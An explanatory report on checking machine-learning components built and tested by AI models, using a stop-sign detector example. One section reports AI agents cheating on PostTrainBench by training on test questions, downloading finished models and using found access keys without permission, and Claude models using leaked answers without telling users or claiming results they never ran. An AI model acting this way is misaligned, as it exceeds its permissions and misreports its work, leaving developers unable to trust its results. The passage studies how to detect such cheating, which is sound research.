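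The disagreement shows why separate evaluators are useful even when they study the developer's data. METR, which had no product to release, interpreted ambiguous evidence more cautiously. But the public cannot easily judge which interpretation is better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions.

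### Agents that run whole machine-learning projects

An AI agent can also train and test a separate, smaller model, which is closer to building a stop-sign detector. *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one powerful chip to improve a small language model's score on a particular benchmark. The agents could freely search the web, collect data and run experiments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Google model's score to 89% on a test of using software functions, higher than the score of the version professionally trained to follow instructions.

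Some agents cheated by training the model on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found, without permission, to generate training data. The set-up made cheating tempting because each agent received a file that, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026), scored the model on the benchmark's actual test set. Some rules in the agents' instructions appear to have been added in response to cheating in early trials, and such rules cannot cover kinds of cheating that nobody has seen yet.

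Hiding the verification data from the agent would prevent it from training on the test questions, but not from secretly generating training data with another company's model or using a downloaded model. Both undermine the project's records. In the first case, the developer no longer knows which model family the component learned from. The developer might then use that company's model as an independent verifier, without suspecting that it could share mistakes with the training data. A downloaded model causes the same problem because its original training data may be unknown.

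*The More You Automate, the Less You See* examined AI systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four ways in which their results can mislead. Each could occur in the stop-sign project:

| Failure | Possible example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | The agent tests the detector on clear daytime photographs | A comparison of the test set with the driving conditions |
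| Data leakage | Frames from the verification data are also in the training data | A search for matching images |
| Misuse of metrics | The agent reports how many signs the detector finds but not its false alarms | The pass criteria, if someone fixed them beforehand |
| Selection after the fact | The agent trains many detectors and reports only the best test score | A record of every training run and test |

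The last failure can make a detector appear to meet a requirement it does not meet, even if the report contains no false statement. Suppose a detector finds 94% of signs, just below York's requirement of 95%. On a test of 500 frames, it has about a 20% chance of scoring at least 95% by luck. If an agent trains 20 such detectors that miss different frames, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The final report would contain a real test score, but readers would need the record of the other 19 detectors to see that it means little. The developer could then test the chosen detector on 500 new frames, where it would again have only about a 20% chance of passing.

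The agent's own account is not a safe substitute for that record. Anthropic gave Claude models programming tasks whose files contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. In another session, an early version of the model could not run code but reported that one of its two game strategies had won "decisively" in its runs. Such clear falsehoods are uncommon. An automatic check flagged a contradiction between the final report and the actual work in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes on one set of tasks. The model seems to leave out how it got an answer much more often than it invents a result.

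Researchers detect cheating in two main ways. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so researchers know where each shortcut is and can measure how often agents take it, but they learn nothing about shortcuts they didn't think of. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read records from throughout training. On one large group of programming tasks, Opus 4.8 found that Mythos 5.1 had earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, Opus 4.8 flagged attempts to cheat in 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model.

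The low rate of successful cheating depends on Opus 4.8 detecting the cheats. Older Claude models overlooked flaws in many of the computer-use environments, so the count may omit some successful cheats. A developer could estimate how many by having people, or an unrelated model, read a random sample of the episodes that Opus 4.8 classified as honest.

Neither method would find the stop-sign detector's blind spot, because an agent that omits snow-covered signs from the domain description has not cheated, and its logs would look normal.

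## Evidence that does not depend on the generating model

To catch an unintentional omission, such as the missing snow, the developer needs information that the generating model did not shape. This could come from photographs of the road, the experience of people who drive in winter, or a mathematical proof. Each source guards against only some of the ways the same mistake can enter both the detector and its tests. For example, random photographs will include snow-covered signs, but they help little if the generating model labels them.

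| Remedy | Shared errors it can expose | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random field data, with labels from people or instruments | Missing cases, wrong labels, artefacts | Narrowed requirements, very rare conditions | Driving, surveying and labelling |
| Hazard lists and test cases that people write before development | Gaps in the requirements and domain description | Conditions those people forget | Experts' time |
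| Physics-based simulators | Wrong labels, failures in staged conditions | Conditions nobody simulates, differences from real cameras | Building and validating the simulator |
| Formal verification | Faults in code, some faults in networks | Mistakes in the property | Specialist work, limits on network size |
| Metamorphic tests, which check how outputs change when inputs change | Inconsistent outputs, without any labels | Errors that stay the same after the change | Sorting faults from false alarms |
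| Tests from another model family | Mistakes peculiar to one family | Mistakes that many models make | Low |

### Random photographs from the road

Field data is independent only if the generating model does not choose the images, filter them or suggest their labels. A developer could draw random places and times from a year of recorded driving and keep every frame drawn, including those that look unusable.

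In the York example, trained staff draw the boxes by hand, but a person can also overlook a sign that is white all over. A measured label avoids this problem. If surveyors have recorded the position of every stop sign on the route, the car's position shows which frames should contain a sign within 80 metres, regardless of what the image shows. The survey also supplies the true positions for checking the 1.2-metre requirement. Someone has to keep the survey up to date, and a person still has to draw the boxes.

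If the detector really finds 97% of signs, the developer needs one random frame from each of roughly 630 signs to have an 80% chance of confirming the 95% requirement with 95% confidence. Hundreds of frames of the same sign cannot replace frames of different signs, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

A detector can also have a high average score despite the blind spot. If snow covers 1% of signs, missing all of them lowers the overall detection rate by only one percentage point, and the detector may still find more than 95% of signs. The developer therefore needs a separate sample of snow-covered signs as well as the random one.

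Field data costs more per image than generated data, but it is the only remedy here that directly measures the gap between scores on generated and real images. In the ImageNet experiment, that gap was at least 21 percentage points for every generator.

### Hazard lists written before development

Field data shows how the detector performs, but not whether the requirement is right. If the generating model has narrowed "any stop sign" to "any legible stop sign", someone has to notice the change. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Verification of the learned model* that turning requirements into tests takes knowledge of the application, because part of the intent is implicit. People who maintain roads in winter or investigate collisions have that knowledge. They should list what to test before they read the model's domain description, so that its omissions don't influence them.

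The best evidence for this remedy comes from small programs. Haeri and Ghelichi's tester caught every bug once it had the full rules as a checklist. Even eight separate test suites written without the rules, taken together, caught far fewer. Tests based on the rules also never rejected a correct program, whereas a tester told only to try edge cases rejected 33% of correct programs.

Haeri and Ghelichi had written those rules themselves, so they repeated the comparison on six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the one for checking book numbers. Tests based on the standards caught every bug, while tests not based on them caught 32%. A developer can therefore get some independent requirements with little effort from existing documents, such as national regulations on road signs. The rules help with omissions, such as leaving out snow, but they made no difference on tasks where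 the algorithm was the difficult part.

People can leave some of the test writing to a model. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The comparison is uneven because the model had a description of each bug and its fix, while people had written their tests for general use. But the result suggests it would be sensible for people to name the hazard and for a model to turn it into tests.

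### Simulators that calculate the label

If a physics-based simulator calculates the labels, the generating model's errors cannot enter the test data through labelling, provided that model did not write the rule for which signs count. If the generating model chooses the scenes, the simulator will still contain no snow-covered signs unless someone asks for them.

A simulator can also test the requirement itself. In one method that Paterson and colleagues describe, developers simulate a system that meets the machine-learning requirements and observe what happens. For example, they could simulate a car that detects every legible stop sign and no others, then drive it through a snowy town. The car would fail to stop at some junctions where snow hid the sign, so the developers would learn that the narrower requirement is unsafe before anyone trained a detector.

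Simulators also have faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that searching with several simulators was better than searching with one at finding failures that do not depend on the simulator. One simulator, Udacity, introduced spurious failures. The paper recommends repeating at least the final failures in a second simulator. This removes false alarms, but it cannot reveal a failure that neither simulator can produce. For example, if both simulators draw snow only on the ground, a developer needs photographs to discover what they leave out.

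### Proofs and the properties they check

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or network has a stated property for every input the property covers. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's tendencies. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with language-model judges on 553 faults planted in the recorded evidence for two research papers. The checker found every fault, while the judges, given the same evidence, found 61.8% and 57.7%. Fixed rules have this advantage only for the kinds of fault they were written to detect.

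The property is therefore the weak point. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model solved 85.0% of the problems without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only part of the required behaviour.

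AI agents also wrote the correct specifications in this study, but they had the known solution and tests written by people. The important factor seems to be whether the author of a property has independent information about what the program should do. A model that works from the program itself can write a wrong specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty programs, and only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. Specifications that were wrong because of the faulty code were more common than ones that were merely too weak.

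Paterson and colleagues note that current proof methods cannot handle many of the networks used in industry. For the stop-sign detector, proofs about the ordinary software around the network may be more useful. An engineer could write the property "every labelled sign counts towards the score, however much of it is hidden" and use a proof checker to check the scoring code against it. That would rule out scoring code that skips mostly covered signs.

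### Tests that compare outputs

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. DeepRoad, the tool in AMLAS's example, is an early use of this method for driving systems, according to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). A developer could take a photograph in which the detector finds a clean sign and gradually add snow to the sign. The sign is still there, so the detector should still find it. If the detector stops finding the sign when snow covers 40% of it, the developer has found a possible fault without labelling anything.

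Whether a metamorphic test reveals a fault depends on the starting image. A detector that misses a sign both before and after the image is changed passes because its output is consistent. This is one reason a labelled test set finds more faults, as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes for language tasks.

Someone also has to decide which relation should hold. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people usually guess relations, extract them from data or collect them from crowds, so the relations may be wrong. If the generating model writes the relation, it might allow a sign to go undetected once snow hides the lettering, and the test would then pass a component with that blind spot.

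Property-based tests similarly check a general rule, such as "sorting a list never changes its length", on many generated inputs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two AI tools to write such tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, so a model can write properties that expose real faults in established software.

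Results are less reliable when nobody checks the properties. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often wrote properties that were trivial or false. In Haeri and Ghelichi's trial, a property-based tester without the rules caught 28 of 30 bugs but also invented requirements. A person can review a short list of properties much faster than thousands of labels, so the remedy still takes little work even with that review.

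### Tests from another model family

Konstantinou and colleagues found that a fresh session helps a tester because it hides the code. However, it does not change the tester's training. Using a model from another family changes some of the training, but the correlation studies suggest that most of the shared error remains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that a different company's name is weak evidence of independence because two models may have learned from the same public data, descend from the same base model, or run with the same tools and instructions. They may also check the work against the same faulty specification.

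Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the benefit of a second model on the 30 items and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the items. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87.

This comparison does not separate independence from ability, because GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Claude. On the 29 items for which Song had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also used a program to match reported problems to planted errors and did not check its results by hand.

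The benefit also depended on the task. Reviewers from other families scored higher than Claude on documents, but Claude scored highest on code. This gives some support for having another family review the stop-sign project's domain description, which is a document, even if the generating model's own family reviews the code.

### Planting known faults

None of these remedies removes all dependence, so the developer should measure what is left. One way is to plant faults and count how many each tester misses. For the stop-sign detector, an engineer could train one version on data without boxes around snow-covered signs, another on data without night scenes, and a third on data with every box shifted. The engineer could also use collision records to find ideas for other faults. Each tester would then examine every version without knowing what is wrong with it.

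Ghanem proposes comparing the result with the tester's performance on faults that the builder really made:

dependence ratio = share of the builder's own faults missed / share of independently planted faults missed

Suppose a tester misses 18 of the builder's 40 known faults (45%) and 20 of 200 planted ones (10%). The ratio of the two miss rates is 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.7. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the tester is no worse at finding the builder's faults than anyone else's. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each class of fault and again after every model update, but reports no experiment with it.

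The developer has to find the builder's 40 faults without relying on this tester, for example by using field data, because the tester's own list would leave out the faults it missed. A high ratio does not prove that shared training is the cause. The builder's faults may be harder for any tester to find, since routine tests have already removed the easy ones. Giving both sets of faults to an unrelated tester would help settle this. If its ratio is also 4.5, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

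The timing of planted faults also matters. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes planting 60,780 faults in 145 proposed code changes and then having models write tests for the changed code. The tests revealed 2.4% to 4.8% of the faults and enforced another 8.4% to 16.9%, meaning they treated the faulty behaviour as correct. Developers should count enforced faults separately from missed ones, because a test that enforces a fault does more harm by failing when somebody repairs the program.

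### Comparing failures on generated and field data

Dependence can also appear as a difference in failure rates between generated and field frames. If the detector misses signs in 1% of 10,000 generated frames and 4% of 500 field frames, the gap is three percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7), and the generated tests are too easy. If the gap disappears when the developer compares only frames with the same weather, light and obstruction, the generator probably produces too few hard cases. If the gap remains, the cause is more likely to be wrong labels or artefacts.

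Finding no gap is weaker evidence. If the detector missed 1% in both sets, the interval would still include a difference of almost one percentage point in either direction, and a rare blind spot can easily cause a smaller difference than that.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two testers' finds can give an estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of bugs in a program. If the testers find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these are the same, then:

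estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Song's experiment is a good test because the true number of errors was 150. In the first round, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. GPT-5.4 therefore found 35 of Claude's 56 errors, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all errors, the total would be 64 / 0.625, or about 102. Together the reviewers had found 85, so the estimate implies that about 17 remained, when the actual number was 65.

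The estimate is too low because the reviewers tended to find the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of the errors that Claude had found but only 42.7% of all errors. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each reviewer finds a given error, and N the true total. The expected number of common finds is N × (E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)), so the estimate comes out at about:

N × E[p₁] × E[p₂] / (E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂))

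If the covariance is zero, this equals N. In Song's data, the product of the average detection rates is 0.159 and the covariance is about 0.074, which gives 150 × 0.159 / 0.233, or 102 again.

Two testers from one family can do far worse. Song's counts imply that Claude's second and third reviews found 37 and 29 errors, with 21 in common, which gives an estimated total of 51. The two reviews had found 45 different errors, so a developer would conclude that about six remained, when 105 actually did. The more alike two testers are, the fewer remaining errors this calculation estimates.

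With only two sources, nobody can test whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out for surveys of people. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful estimates. More complex formulas account for some faults being harder to find than others. But a kind of fault that every tester always misses does not appear in the counts, so a developer should treat the estimated number of faults as a lower limit when the testers may share blind spots.

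### When people rely on AI summaries

Several of these remedies depend on people, who might now work from summaries written by the generating model. If an engineer starts from the model's domain description, the conditions it lists will probably guide the review. If the list omits snow, the engineer may never consider it, but the safety case would still record a human check.

Research on automation supports this objection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following an automated aid's wrong advice from missing a problem the aid did not flag. Leaving snow off the list makes the second error more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Drawing a missing box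 likewise takes more effort than accepting an image without one.

The objection therefore rules out some ways of organising human review, but not human review itself. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. A reviewer could write a list of hazards and submit it before reading the model's version, and labellers could draw boxes on unmarked images. Ghanem expects a reviewer's dependence ratio to be higher when the reviewer has seen the machine's verdict, but nobody has tested this prediction directly. A project could test it by planting errors in some of the summaries it gives to reviewers.

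Reviewers also need a rule about their own use of AI models. If a reviewer asks the same model family for a list of winter hazards, that list is not a separate source, even if the reviewer copies it out by hand.

### A strong related tester or a weak unrelated one

A related tester may still find more faults than an unrelated one because it is better at testing. In the developer–tester model, a related tester that missed 40% of the hard faults did better than the mediocre unrelated one, even though its dependence ratio would be about 3.9 and the unrelated tester's would be 1. The ratio measures how misleading a tester's score on planted faults is, but it does not show which tester to choose.

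Song's results give the objection some support. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another family, scored 24% to 27%, and a fresh copy of Claude scored 28.6%. However, the errors were planted, so the experiment could not show how much worse Claude would do if it repeated its own mistakes.

A more capable tester may still miss mistakes made by its own model family. Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. If this also holds for newer models and for testing, a strong model is most useful for checking another family's work.

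A developer who can use only one tester should choose the one that misses the fewest of the builder's real faults, even if it is related to the builder. A developer who can use two will often do best with a strong related tester and a reasonably good unrelated one. Neither choice replaces field data, because even two testers may overlook the same condition.

### An example argument for the stop-sign detector

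The following argument is an illustration, not accepted practice, and its results are invented. It would support AMLAS claim G5.2, that verification was independent of development. In the example, one model family generated the training images, trained the detector and wrote most of the tests. The main claim is that the detector and its verification are unlikely to share a mistake that would break a safety requirement on the roads where the car will drive. Each way they could come to share such a mistake has its own sub-claim.

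| Route of error | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The tests cover any stop sign, legible or not | Two road-safety engineers interpret the requirement before reading the model's version, and a simulated car tests that version in winter | The engineers may share an assumption |
| Domain description | Conditions missing from the description are rare | Winter drivers write a hazard list first, and reviewers then find no unlisted condition in 600 random road scenes | Up to 0.5% of scenes could have one, at 95% confidence |
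| Missing cases and artefacts | The detector works on real images | It finds 968 of 1,000 random signs and 581 of 600 snow-covered signs | The true rates could be as low as 95.7% and 95.4% |
| Labels | The test labels are correct | A survey shows where the signs are, and two people label each image without seeing the model's labels | The survey may be out of date |
| Scoring | The code counts every labelled sign | A proof checker confirms a property that an engineer wrote, and hand calculations for 50 frames agree | The property may be incomplete |
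| Reading of results | Nobody has explained away a real failure | A reviewer judges each missed sign before seeing the model's explanation | The reviewer may tire or use the same model elsewhere |
| Remaining AI tests | The AI tester can find this builder's faults | It misses 4 of the builder's 40 known faults and 15 of 200 planted ones, a ratio of 1.3 | Some faults may be on neither list |

The developer cannot multiply these doubts together to get one small number because, as in an argument with two legs, several of the sub-claims could be wrong at once. The random road sample supports the sub-claims about the domain, missing cases and labels. If all the driving took place in one mild winter, the evidence about the domain and missing cases would be weaker than it looks. An assessor should therefore begin with how the developer chose the places and dates.

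If the project had started with the misconception about snow, the winter drivers would probably still have listed snow-covered signs. If they had forgotten, the reviewers might still have seen one among the 600 scenes. The chance of that is about 99.8% if snow covers the sign in 1% of scenes, but only 45% if it does so in 0.1%. The human labellers would then have drawn the missing boxes, and the separate sample of snow-covered signs would have shown whether the detector could find them.

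The acceptable doubt depends on what the car does with the detector's output. If a fleet passes ten million stop signs a year, a 0.5% share of unlisted conditions means 50,000 encounters. Lowering that limit to 0.05% would take about 6,000 scenes without an unlisted condition. Demands could rise as follows:

| Use of the detector | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| It reminds a driver who is in full control | A random road sample with human labels, and a hazard list from someone outside the project |
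| It brakes the car while a driver supervises | Also a separate field sample for each serious hazard, measured sign positions, and dependence ratios for all AI testers |
| It controls a car with no driver | Also 6,000 reviewed scenes, verification data that an outside organisation collects and keeps, and a second way to find junctions, such as a surveyed map |

These levels are judgements. Ghanem leaves the acceptable ratio to the person accountable for the system. Some guidance instead sets an upper limit on use. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), for European space projects, excludes software in criticality category A, and EASA plans to start by accepting no AI components at its two highest levels.

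A developer who cannot collect enough examples of snow-covered signs could exclude snowy roads from the operational design domain. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise snow and hand over control or stop. Another team would have to verify that function with its own field data, because a monitor built from the generating model's description of winter could have the same blind spot as the detector.
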